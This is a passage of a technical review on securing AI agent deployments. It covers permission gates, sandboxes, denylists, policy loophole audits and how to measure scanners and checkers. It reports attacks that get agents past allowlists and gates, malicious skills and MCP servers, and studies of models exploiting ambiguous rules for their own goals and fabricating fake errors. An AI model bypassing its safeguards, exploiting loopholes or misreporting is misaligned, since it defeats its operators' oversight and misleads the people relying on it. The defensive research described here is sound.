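| An existing agent's gate | 56 | 84 | 2.1 milliseconds |
| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6.1 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 milliseconds |

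With ShellPlan, agents completed the task in 74 of the 100 harmless runs, down from 93 without a gate. Most of the loss came from four of the ten harmless tasks, which were designed to cause trouble by including requests for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. Completion of those fell from 40 of 40 runs to 25, while completion of ordinary development tasks fell from 53 of 60 to 49. ShellPlan escalated at least one command in 54 of the 100 runs, and the agents still completed the task in 36 of those, 27 times by rewriting the command. The six most capable models completed 56 of their 60 runs. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, compared with 33 without a gate. No person was available to approve escalated commands, so a supervised agent would probably finish more tasks, but with more prompts for approval.

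ShellPlan did less well on recorded sessions. It allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps (75%) in sessions from one coding benchmark, but none of 108 in sessions from another, because the agent began every command by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li suggests adding support, which seems feasible. Until then, an owner should replay some of their own agent's past sessions before adopting such a gate, because the number of read-only steps it blocks depends on how that agent writes commands.

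### Settings that weaken one another

Li's third boundary exists because an agent's settings don't always work independently. If approval also determines whether a command runs inside the sandbox, an owner who adds an allow rule to avoid a prompt may unknowingly let the command run outside it. Neither the rule nor the sandbox setting looks wrong by itself. A checker can find this problem by running the same action under each setting alone and then under both together.

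*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such settings by switching them on and off in six coding agents. The agents worked on 23 tasks in projects that contained misleading instructions, and the study checked separately whether they had done the requested work and whether the attack had taken effect. When agents could act without approval, 95.6% of the attack effects occurred, compared with 29.2% when a second model reviewed their requests. The difference shows the value of that model as a reviewer, rather than the value of a human reviewer.

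In another test, an agent's allowlist rejected a program that the attacker had planted. After finishing its legitimate checks, the agent started the planted program through an allowed one, even though the allowlist worked exactly as written. Another run completed the same task without starting the planted program, so the attack did not help the agent finish its work.

Permissions can also overlap, which makes a configuration look more restrictive than it is. Suppose one rule lets an agent read a file and another lets it read the whole folder. Removing the first rule changes nothing. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when testing whether an agent needs the permissions that a project's instruction file requests. It runs a task with all the permissions and then repeats it with one removed. If the work passes the same tests both times, the permission was unnecessary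 and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious. It first confirms that the removal made something inaccessible, since otherwise the second run wouldn't test whether the permission was needed.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in its evaluation and 3 of 85 benign ones. Checking a file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. The malicious files called for actions unrelated to the task, such as uploading a file during a small code change. Aletheia would find nothing unnecessary in an attack that uses only permissions the task needs. In the example deployment, the agent may need both to read the project folder and to send data to the company host. Each permission would pass the test, although together they allow the leak.

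An owner may not know which settings are active. Zhu and colleagues used source code and official documentation to examine ten kinds of security mechanism in 40 coding agents. In 112 of the 400 cases, they couldn't determine whether the agent had the mechanism or what its default was. About half of the mechanisms they confirmed to exist were off by default. If the documentation doesn't make a setting clear, the owner can check it by running the configured agent and trying a forbidden but harmless action.

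### Denylists, allowlists and isolation

The same experiment shows what several restrictions cost in lost work. "Work completed" is the share of checks on the requested work that passed.

| Restriction | Attack effects without it | Attack effects with it | Change in work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | +5.2 points |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | −1.5 points |
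| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | +0.3 points |
| No network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | −24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | −34.0 points |

The denylist appears to be the best choice, with almost no successful attacks and more work completed. This is consistent with ShellSieve because Zhu and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance and did not search for other commands with the same effect, whereas ShellSieve searches only for those. More work was completed partly because some attacks had spoiled it when there was no denylist, for instance by putting secret keys into a report. A denylist can therefore stop a known mistake with little effort, but the 1.3% figure is little evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who knows the list.

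Each restriction also had its own tasks and attacks, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Results for a single restriction varied widely between agents, even though they all used the same language model. With the allowlist on, between 18% and 95% of attack effects still occurred. An allowlist is the fail-safe choice in principle, but a list of program names allows everything those programs can do, which is why ShellPlan also restricts their arguments.

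Isolation restricts what a program can reach, whichever command the attacker finds. It also blocks legitimate work that needs the same resource. When Zhu and colleagues cut off the network, agents passed 162 fewer checks, 161 of which concerned steps that required a connection. Isolation also allows harmful uses of anything it permits. Jing wrote the gate's policy as an operating-system profile and reran the 65 scripts. Eight of the 25 harmful effects still occurred, some of them because a profile that lets a program change a folder also lets it destroy the folder's contents.

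Jing's comparison is small and tests Jing's own gate, but few other comparisons exist. Rashidi's July 2026 survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and Rashidi found that none of them compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. None had tested its defence against the bypasses that ShellSieve found, either.

*Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company policies that combined restrictions such as limited credentials, restricted network access and read-only file systems. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%. The model whose success rate fell least lost the most efficiency. The researchers also checked whether tasks were still solvable under that policy, to separate the agents' own failures from tasks that the policy made impossible.

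For the company in the example, isolation is the best protection for the credentials file, because the agent shouldn't need to read it to answer customers or work on the software. The company could move the file out of the project folder or hide it from every program that the agent starts, including the skill's script. It can't cut off the network without stopping legitimate reports, so it should restrict connections to the one host and limit what the agent can send there. Refunds should go through a tool that itself checks the amount and the recorded approval. A denylist is still useful for catching an agent's common mistakes, as long as the company doesn't rely on it being complete.

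## Checking written safety policies for loopholes

A refund tool can check the amount and the manager's approval only if the company has defined which amount to check and what counts as an approval. The example deployment's only guidance is one sentence requiring a manager's approval for any refund above $100. Solvers and sandbox tests start from a fixed interpretation of such a sentence. If it can be read two ways, the same configuration may be bypassable under one reading but not the other.

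### Four faults in a refund rule

| Fault | How it could affect refunds | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A case the policy doesn't cover | The agent pays two refunds of $90 on one order, and the limit applies to each refund, not to their total | Apply the limit to all refunds on an order |
| A term with two defensible readings | A customer returns a $95 item that cost $10 to ship, and "refund" may or may not include shipping | Define the amount as everything paid back |
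| Two clauses that conflict | Another clause promises a refund for faulty goods within the hour, and no manager is on duty | State which clause takes precedence |
| A condition nobody can verify | Another clause waives approval if a manager has agreed by phone, and nobody records the calls | Accept only approvals recorded in the company's system |

An uncovered case or an ambiguous term leaves the agent a choice, whereas conflicting clauses force it to break one of them. Which one it breaks can depend on their order. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave conflicting instructions to 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. Putting the policy at the start of the operator's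 standing instructions didn't reliably help. Every Qwen model followed the later line in most conflicts, whereas gpt-oss, when it acted, followed the policy in most of them. If a company doesn't rank its clauses, the one the agent follows therefore depends on the layout of the prompt and the choice of model.

An agent may also respond to a conflict by making something up. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, reports that agents fabricated answers, such as fake error codes, when no honest response could satisfy all their rules, and that they kept doing so once they had started. An agent that can neither pay a refund nor tell the customer that it needs a manager might report a technical fault instead.

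### An audit of two customer-service policies

Some of these faults are visible in the text before any agent runs. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) of the travel technology company Amadeus audited the airline and retail policies of $\tau^2$-bench, the customer-service benchmark that the developers of LEANGUARD and NOMOS used. Cao defines a loophole as a point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the written text.

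In the first stage, Cao asked four questions about each clause:

- **Scope:** does the clause cover this scenario?
- **Boundary:** does it settle edge cases, such as a change that costs nothing?
- **Composition:** is the result clear when several clauses apply?
- **Assumption:** does it depend on something the policy never states?

A language model helped to suggest candidates, and Cao decided which were real.

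The second stage used records of 1,968 runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. When an agent failed a task, Cao counted the task as affected by a loophole only if the agent had relied on a particular clause, that clause was ambiguous or didn't cover the case, and a competent person could have defended the same decision.

Cao found 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. The first stage identified all 17 from the text alone. The second stage confirmed five, all in the airline policy, and added none. Ten were cases that the policy didn't cover, four depended on an undefined concept, and three involved combinations of clauses. None was a direct contradiction. Cao's categories don't include conditions that nobody can verify, so the audit doesn't show how common they are.

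One confirmed loophole involves the airline's cheapest tickets. Customers can't change flights on these tickets, but they can upgrade to a better cabin. The policy leaves unclear whether they can then change the upgraded ticket. Each step is permitted, so upgrading and then changing flights is a bypass if the airline meant to prevent that result.

Both gaps in the retail policy were harmless in practice. For instance, the policy is unclear about whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it. But modifying an order changes its status, and the retail tools then reject any further change, so no agent could act on the more permissive reading. The airline's tools check less, and according to its policy, the software doesn't verify whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation.

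Cao suggests that loopholes become exploitable when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce. That fits both cases, but the airline has both the more complex policy and the weaker tools, so two domains aren't enough to tell how much each factor matters. The retail result is still useful to the company in the example, because a refund tool that adds up the payments on each order would stop the two $90 refunds even if nobody corrected the sentence.

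### When a policy gap looks like an agent's error

The benchmark scores an agent by comparing its actions and the final state of the database with a single expected result. An agent that follows another defensible reading of the policy fails, and this counts as the agent's mistake.

The airline's compensation rule shows how this happens. If a customer complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel the booking, the agent can offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". On a strict reading, the customer gets nothing without a change or cancellation, but the person who wrote the expected answers assumed that neither was required. All 12 runs of one task failed. In one of them, GPT-5 changed the flights first, as the strict reading requires, and then issued the expected $150 certificate. It scored zero because the flight change made the database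 differ from the expected one.

Loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Agents succeeded in 37% of runs on these tasks, compared with 51% on the others. GPT-5 had the highest success rate on the unaffected tasks, at 64.5%, but dropped the most, to 32.1% on the affected ones. The other two models each dropped about five points. Repeated runs of the same model on the same task also varied more when the task was affected.

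Ambiguity doesn't explain all of these failures. In another compensation task, tool errors or missing data ended all four of Kimi's runs before the agent made any decision about compensation. Mistral twice offered compensation based on a customer's false claim to be a Gold member, although the database held the real status. That is an agent error, even though the customer qualified for another reason. With only seven tasks, a few such cases can change the averages noticeably.

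Better support comes from a revision that the benchmark's maintainers were making at the same time. They changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified. If the two selections were unrelated, there would be a 1.6% chance of all seven being among the 29. But the maintainers didn't change the policy text, so new tasks can run into the same gaps. Cao recommends adding a sentence to the policy instead, for example that agents shouldn't propose an upgrade to get around a restriction unless the customer asks for it.

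When a policy clause is at fault, the owner of a deployment may mistakenly replace the model or add an instruction for one customer's case. A simple test is to show the clause and the disputed case to several employees who apply the policy. If they also disagree about the case, the clause probably needs rewriting.

### Using disagreement to find faults

Researchers have similarly used disagreement between models to test *model specifications*, the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) sampled 150,000 random pairs of values, such as business optimisation and doing the task as instructed, from a list of 3,307. Language models then wrote requests in which an answer had to favour one value over the other. One request asks for a paragraph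 promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing will halve its costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, another model graded every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. If $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s grade for value $v$, the disagreement on request $x$ among a set of models $M$ is the larger of two standard deviations:

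$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{STD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models. To find out whether the disagreement pointed to faults in a specification, the researchers tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. Three judge models read the whole spec and voted on whether each answer complied.

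All five models failed on the same request in 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the specification, there may be no answer that complies. The researchers read examples and found some real contradictions. In one, refusing a request broke the principle of assuming good intentions, while answering it broke a safety principle because the information might be misused.

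The judges disagreed as well. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the 5,000 answers they reviewed, while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Their overall agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The specification's requirement of factual accuracy doesn't settle which judge was right.

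These disagreements show where a document needs a definition or an example, but they also make the failure rates uncertain. The requests came from random pairs of values, so the rates don't indicate how often ordinary users encounter a contradiction. The method can also miss a fault if every model interprets an ambiguous clause the same way. Still, a company could apply it to its own policy by generating cases where clauses conflict, running several models on them, and reading the cases where the models disagree.

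### Turning clauses into test cases

Generated conflicts may not test every clause. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes POLARIS, which starts from the clauses instead and works in three steps.

A language model first splits the policy into single prohibitions and translates each into a logical formula that describes a violation. For the refund rule, the formula could be

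$$\forall x:\ \text{Refund}(x) \wedge \text{amount}(x) > 100 \wedge \neg\text{Approved}(x) \implies \text{Violation}(R)$$

where $R$ identifies the clause. POLARIS then builds a graph from all the formulas, with people and objects as nodes and actions as the links between them. It merges nodes with similar meanings, and a language model adds plausible links that the policy doesn't mention, such as one between a laboratory and the chemicals in it. Finally, the program follows random paths through the graph, and a language model turns each path into a realistic request. A path can cross several clauses, so a request can combine prohibitions that the policy lists separately.

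Lu and colleagues applied POLARIS to 16 policies from nine AI companies and to the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. Generating 28,660 requests took just under five hours and cost $70.52. They report clause coverage of 100%, meaning POLARIS produced at least one request that violates each rule. This figure doesn't measure whether the tested models obeyed the rules, or whether the tests reached every exception and borderline case within a rule. POLARIS discards formulas that look malformed or unreliable. If the 100% excludes clauses whose formulas were discarded, it overstates how much of the original text the tests cover.

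POLARIS's requests exposed more failures on all six models tested than an automated method given the same number of attempts. One judge model also counted 13,722 harmful answers from Mistral-7B, compared with 2,850 for the best existing benchmark, but such counts favour methods that send more requests. All six models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and each test was a single question to a chatbot, so the results are weak evidence about current agents that use tools.

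The logic improved the tests only slightly. When the researchers had a language model write violating requests from the policy text alone, 88.9% of the requests matched a prohibition, compared with 92.9% for POLARIS. The clearer benefit of the logic is that testers can trace each failed test to the clause it violates.

Translating policies into formulas loses some of their meaning. A language model that checked the formulas rated 92.06% of them as logically correct, with a low of 78% for the Chinese rules on synthetic media. Lu and colleagues argue that their filter removes the effect of the remaining errors, but a well-formed formula can still be wrong, like NOMOS's rule about overdue bills. Even a correct formula captures only one reading of the policy. For example, whoever defines $\text{amount}(x)$ decides whether it includes shipping, and every test then uses that definition.

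The formulas also describe only what the policy prohibits. POLARIS could generate a customer who demands $150 without approval, but nothing in the formulas would mark two refunds of $90 as a violation. Its tests show whether a model follows the written policy, but someone still needs to audit the clauses to find what the policy leaves out.

### Models that choose the convenient reading

Loopholes matter mainly because an agent may not resolve ambiguities as a sensible employee would. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested what models do when one reading of a request suits a goal they have been given. In one experiment, the model had instructions to keep as many of its objects as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Giving away exactly one object satisfies that request only on an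 unnatural reading of "some".

Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, or 66%. It usually did so even when it had 10,000 objects, and however little they were worth. Gemini-2.0-Flash behaved similarly, while the Qwen models usually gave away more than one. When asked what the user wanted, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini-2.0-Flash always answered that the user wanted more than one object, so they had not misunderstood the request.

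Choi and colleagues also used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose result depends on how one groups the terms. Each rule set the score in a card game, and a second version swapped the scores. A model that always groups the terms the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Larger models tended to score above 50 because they changed the grouping in their own favor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most among the proprietary models, but still scored far below 100. A version with tax rules gave similar results, but many models judged that the government would prefer people to pay less tax, so it is unclear whether they identified any conflict.

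Models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 generally didn't exploit the ambiguities, which suggests that longer reasoning doesn't automatically lead to this behaviour. The experiments also don't show that models look for loopholes on their own initiative, because the instructions gave them the conflicting goal. But a deployment can easily contain such a goal. For example, a company that tells its agent to resolve complaints quickly gives it a reason to prefer whichever reading of the refund rule avoids waiting for a manager.

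In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real regulations with loopholes that authorities had later closed, and removed the corrections. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose strategies that scored well in simulations of these rules, without asking it to find loopholes. Its strategies matched 61% of the historical corrections. Before this training, the model matched 54% with the same number of attempts, so it already had much of the ability. Language models ran the simulations and judged the matches, although the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

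Liu and colleagues added a correction to the rules after each successful loophole and continued training. In five environments where they did this for 100 rounds, new loopholes kept appearing, and later strategies often reworded the same mechanism to comply with the correction. For example, if the company banned two refunds on the same order on the same day, refunds on consecutive days would still comply. A limit on the total refunded for each order would address repeated refunds whatever their timing.

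Asking the model to check itself was not a reliable remedy. When the researchers asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitable. It did better when a strategy raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, and worse when the problem came from procedure or from several rules acting together.

### How precise to make the rules

Making every clause precise would remove many of these choices, but precise rules can handle individual cases badly. A tool can easily enforce the $100 limit, but the limit makes a customer with an obviously faulty $101 kettle wait for a manager while a suspicious $99 claim goes through. Adding exceptions for such cases creates more clauses that can interact. In Cao's audit, the airline policy has 24 conditional clauses and 15 loopholes, while the retail policy has 13 conditional clauses and two loopholes. Two policies can't establish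 a trend, but they are a reason to doubt that longer policies have fewer loopholes.

The alternative is a broad standard, such as "refund what a fair employee would refund". It can handle cases that nobody predicted, but no solver can check it, and two reviewers may disagree about whether the agent followed it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that legal systems can use broad standards because courts, appeals and precedents limit how people interpret them. AI systems mostly lack such institutions. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. It shut a couple in the lift to keep them safe after being told of a deadly virus and a lockdown.

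He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One rewrites ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement, and the other tells the models that apply a rule how to interpret it. Both made a panel of models more consistent on 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations. This makes checks more useful because the verdict depends less on which model gives it. But the panel could also agree on a reading the company never intended, so the policy's owners still need to confirm it.

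In most deployments, a policy should be precise where a wrong reading could do serious or irreversible harm and leave the rest to judgement. The company in the example should have exact rules for the credentials file and for how much money the agent can pay out, but a standard is enough for how to apologise for a late delivery. It could also add a clause that sends anything the policy doesn't cover to a manager, which applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to a written policy. This works only if the agent recognises that a case isn't covered. An agent that treats two refunds of $90 as two ordinary refunds won't escalate either, so the refund tool should still enforce the limit on the total.

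## Measuring a checker and interpreting a pass

Suppose the company limits total refunds per order, rewrites the refund clause and runs its checker again, and the checker reports no faults. The probability that the configuration contains a fault depends on how often the checker misses faults, how often it flags sound configurations, and how common faults were before the check.

To measure a checker, testers run it on configurations whose condition they already know and count four results. True positives ($TP$) are faulty configurations that it flags, and false negatives ($FN$) are faulty ones that it passes. True negatives ($TN$) are sound configurations that it passes, and false positives ($FP$) are sound ones that it flags. Then

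$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

Recall matters most to someone relying on a pass, because every false negative is a fault the checker missed. Precision measures only what share of the flags are real faults, so a checker can have high precision and still miss nearly every fault.

### Labels and a trivial baseline

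Counting a checker's misses requires first deciding which configurations are faulty. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) collects 1,187 agent configurations from six sources and records how each source's labels were made. Each configuration lists the capabilities an agent has for a task, and the checker must flag those that the task doesn't need. The labels therefore concern excess privilege, which can contribute to a bypass but doesn't establish that one exists.

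For 661 of the configurations, two language models judged which capabilities were unnecessary, and a capability counted as excess only if both agreed. Testing either model as a checker would be pointless, because each had already flagged every capability labelled "excess" and so would have 100% recall by construction. The researchers instead tested a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, which had played no part in the labelling. The test may still not be fully independent, since models from different companies can share the same preferences.

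They also scored a trivial checker that flags every capability. It can't miss anything, so its recall is 100%, and its precision is simply the share of capabilities that are excess, which was 43%. Its F1, the measure that combines precision and recall, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.430 \times 1}{0.430 + 1} = 0.601$$

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 43.0% | 100% | 0.601 |
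| One rule, for privilege escalation | 81.1% | 1.0% | 0.020 |
| Five rules combined | 51.1% | 91.0% | 0.654 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.4% | 83.9% | 0.695 |

The first row puts the five rules' score of 0.654 in context, since it is only 0.053 better than the score with no analysis at all. The model did better than the rules by 0.048 on the 1,182 configurations for which both produced a usable verdict (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.074). It produced no usable verdict on the other five, one of which was an MCP server with 622 capabilities, 337 of them excess. Counting missing verdicts as passes would have added hundreds of misses from that server alone.

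F1 also leaves out the true negatives. The table implies that 430 of every 1,000 capabilities are excess and that the five rules flag about 391 of them. But the rules also flag about 375 of the 570 capabilities that the tasks need, so their specificity is 34%. An owner who removed everything flagged would disable most agents, and about one in six of the remaining capabilities would still be excess.

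### A perfect score from the order of a list

The pooled scores conceal large differences between the six sources. This table gives the F1 for each.

| Source | Basis of the labels | Flag everything | Five rules | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI agent projects | Two models agree | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n workflow templates | Two models agree | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| MCP servers | Two models agree | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
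| InjecAgent, a set of attack tests | Known attacker tools | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| SWE-agent coding sessions | Unused in one session | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| Synthetic configurations | Added by the researchers | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |

Both methods scored highest, or close to it, on the InjecAgent configurations, but those scores mean little because each configuration puts the tool the user needs before the attacker's tools. Zhao and colleagues wrote a rule that keeps the first item and flags the rest without reading any names or permissions. It found all 510 excess capabilities and raised no false alarms. It was not perfect on any of the other five sources.

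This means the source's results don't show whether Llama understood the permissions or relied on the order of each list. Shuffling the lists before the test would remove that clue.

The ranking of the methods also changes between sources. The model beat the rules on four sources but lost to them on the n8n templates and the coding sessions. On the coding sessions, it did worse than flagging everything, but the labels there are weak because a capability that the agent didn't use in one session may be necessary in the next. The researchers regard the CrewAI and n8n results as the best evidence about the methods themselves, but the labelling models agreed least on those two sources.

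Planting faults deliberately avoids disputes over labels, but the edit itself can give the fault away. Zhao and colleagues tried this with records of agent runs and set five conditions for a fair test:

- The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
- No simple check for traces of the edit can find it.
- Altered and unaltered records are otherwise alike.
- The labels don't depend on any detector.
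- People have confirmed that the fault is real.

In their first set, a check for the inconsistency the edit left found every fault of one kind. Neither set met all five conditions, so they excluded both from their main evidence.

The same conditions would suit a company testing its own checker. If the company made every faulty copy of its configuration by adding a wildcard to the last line, a checker could succeed by looking only at last lines. The company should also hide some kinds of fault from whoever writes the checker's rules or prompts. Otherwise the test measures how well the checker finds faults its developers already had in mind, a limitation that also applied to Agent Audit's 95% recall.

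### Three scanners in one registry

ClawHub, the public hub for OpenClaw skills, displays verdicts from a language-model scanner, a rule-based static-analysis scanner, and VirusTotal. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the verdicts on the 61,990 skills that all three had covered by June 2026. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, or 39%, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner was alone in flagging 15,874.

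Disagreement on this scale shows that the scanners aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show which one is right. They look for different things, and nearly all the flags were for skills rated "suspicious" rather than malicious. The language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

To find out how often the scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose archived files exactly matched the version the scanners had seen. Only 276 qualified, and the researchers sampled 180 of them. Two reviewers with software security experience judged each skill without seeing the scanners' output, then settled disagreements by discussion. The reviewers flagged a skill if it showed a definite concern that called for human review, so a flagged skill was not necessarily malicious. The rates below are weighted to represent all 276 skills, with 95% intervals in brackets.

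| Scanner | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% (52.9–70.2) | 81.3% (76.1–86.7) | 67.4% (56.1–78.2) |
| Static analysis | 21.7% (16.5–27.3) | 95.4% (92.0–98.6) | 74.8% (57.3–91.9) |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% (19.4–31.1) | 84.5% (81.0–87.7) | 50.7% (38.9–62.6) |

The static scanner rarely flags a sound skill, but it passes nearly four in five of the skills the reviewers would have flagged.

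Adding the other two scanners to the language-model scanner helps only a little. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved review. The reviewers' judgements suggest that these include 24% of the 154 skills that no scanner flagged, or about 37. All three scanners together therefore caught about 65% of the skills that deserved review, compared with 61% for the language-model scanner alone, but they also flagged about 31% of the sound skills, compared with 19%.

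These rates apply only to the 276 skills, not the whole registry. A skill qualified only if its author hadn't changed it since the archive's last update in March, and such skills may differ from actively maintained ones.

### Recall depends on which faults are in the test

Three other studies tested checkers on faults chosen by researchers. In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) built 91 tasks with malicious skills and 50 with benign ones, and ran several scanners on the skill files. Ten of the malicious tasks came from published, frequently downloaded skills. The researchers made the other 81 by adding harmful steps to popular benign skills.

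In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 120 malicious MCP servers, ten for each of 12 attack categories, and tested two scanners on them.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that looks for accidental vulnerabilities in servers instead of deliberate attacks. It traces whether input from an agent can reach a dangerous operation in the server's code, then tries to make that happen in a running copy. The researchers compared it with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had judged free of such vulnerabilities.

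| What was tested | Checker | Faulty items caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | VirusTotal | 0 of 91 | 0 of 50 |
| Malicious skills | Cisco's rules | 26 of 91 | 5 of 50 |
| Malicious skills | MalBench, rules | 31 of 91 | 7 of 50 |
| Malicious skills | MalBench, language model | 44 of 91 | 3 of 50 |
| Malicious skills | SkillScan, language model | 50 of 91 | 4 of 50 |
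| Malicious skills | AgentTrap's own language model | 80 of 91 | 2 of 50 |
| Malicious MCP servers | mcp-scan | 4 of 120 | Not tested |
| Vulnerable MCP servers | Cisco's MCP scanner | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |
| Vulnerable MCP servers | MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Vulnerable MCP servers | VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 |

In both studies where researchers tested their own checker against outside ones, theirs did far better. Part of the difference is probably real. For instance, VIPER-MCP examines a server's code, while Cisco's scanner relies on descriptions of the server's tools, which don't reveal this kind of vulnerability. But the tests also favoured the researchers' own checkers. Zhuang and colleagues based their model's prompt partly on their own analysis of plausible attacks, and they had designed most of the attacks in the test.

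VIPER-MCP had a more direct advantage, because it had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers in an earlier scan. Sun and colleagues attribute its ten misses to kinds of vulnerability that it doesn't model. It could hardly have discovered those in its earlier scan, so the misses almost certainly fall among the 63 servers that came from public vulnerability records. If so, its recall on those servers was 53 out of 63, or 84%, compared with 92% overall. That is still much higher than the other two scanners' recall on the full set.

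A single recall figure is an average over kinds of fault. If $w_k$ is the share of faults of kind $k$ in the test and $R_k$ is the checker's recall for that kind, then

$$R = \sum_k w_k R_k$$

A checker's recall can vary widely between categories. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, the other scanner in the test of 120 servers, caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code and none of the ten with misleading descriptions. Its average recall therefore depends heavily on how many attacks of each kind a test includes. That test and AgentTrap both spread their attacks evenly over categories to cover them all, so their averages don't reflect how common each kind is in practice. A company that is mainly worried about one kind of fault should look for the checker's recall on that kind.

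Ten servers per category is also a small sample, and the servers within a category were not independent. The generator assembled them from pools with only 37 malicious parts, so several servers could share the same malicious part.

The test of 120 servers also showed that scanning a server can be dangerous. The scanner mcp-scan has to launch a server to examine it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. A company should run such a scanner only in an isolated copy of its system.

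### Working out the value of a pass

A pass can now be turned into a probability. Let $\pi$ be the *prevalence*, the share of configurations that are faulty before the check, and let $R$ and $S$ be the checker's recall and specificity. A faulty configuration passes with probability $1-R$ and a sound one with probability $S$, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R) + (1-\pi)S}$$

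The registry's static scanner has a recall of 21.67% and a specificity of 95.38%. If 100 of 1,000 configurations are faulty, the scanner passes, on average, 78.3 of the faulty ones and 858.4 of the 900 sound ones. This means 8.4% of the configurations that pass are faulty, compared with 10% before the check. If half of all configurations are faulty, a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to about 45%.

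The table repeats the calculation for the registry's language-model scanner and for a hypothetical checker with the static scanner's specificity but 95% recall.

| Assumed prevalence | After a pass, static scanner | After a pass, language-model scanner | After a pass, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 45.1% | 32.4% | 5.0% |

The uncertainty in the static scanner's recall has little effect on the probability that a configuration it passes is bypassable. At 10% prevalence, that probability is 8.4%, and it stays between 7.8% and 8.9% for any recall within the measured interval. Perfect specificity would lower it only to 8.0%.

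The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. A pass multiplies the odds by $(1-R)/S$. That factor is 0.82 for the static scanner and 0.05 for the checker with 95% recall. For VirusTotal on the AgentTrap skills, the factor is 1. VirusTotal passed every skill, malicious or benign, so a pass gave no information even though its specificity was 100%.

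All three prevalences are assumptions, and the right value for each depends heavily on what counts as a fault. Only 0.16% of the skills in the survey of public hubs were confirmed as malicious, whereas most of the denylists that blocked a given file operation blocked it incompletely. An owner checking whether a denylist is complete should therefore assume a much higher prevalence than one checking whether a skill is malicious.

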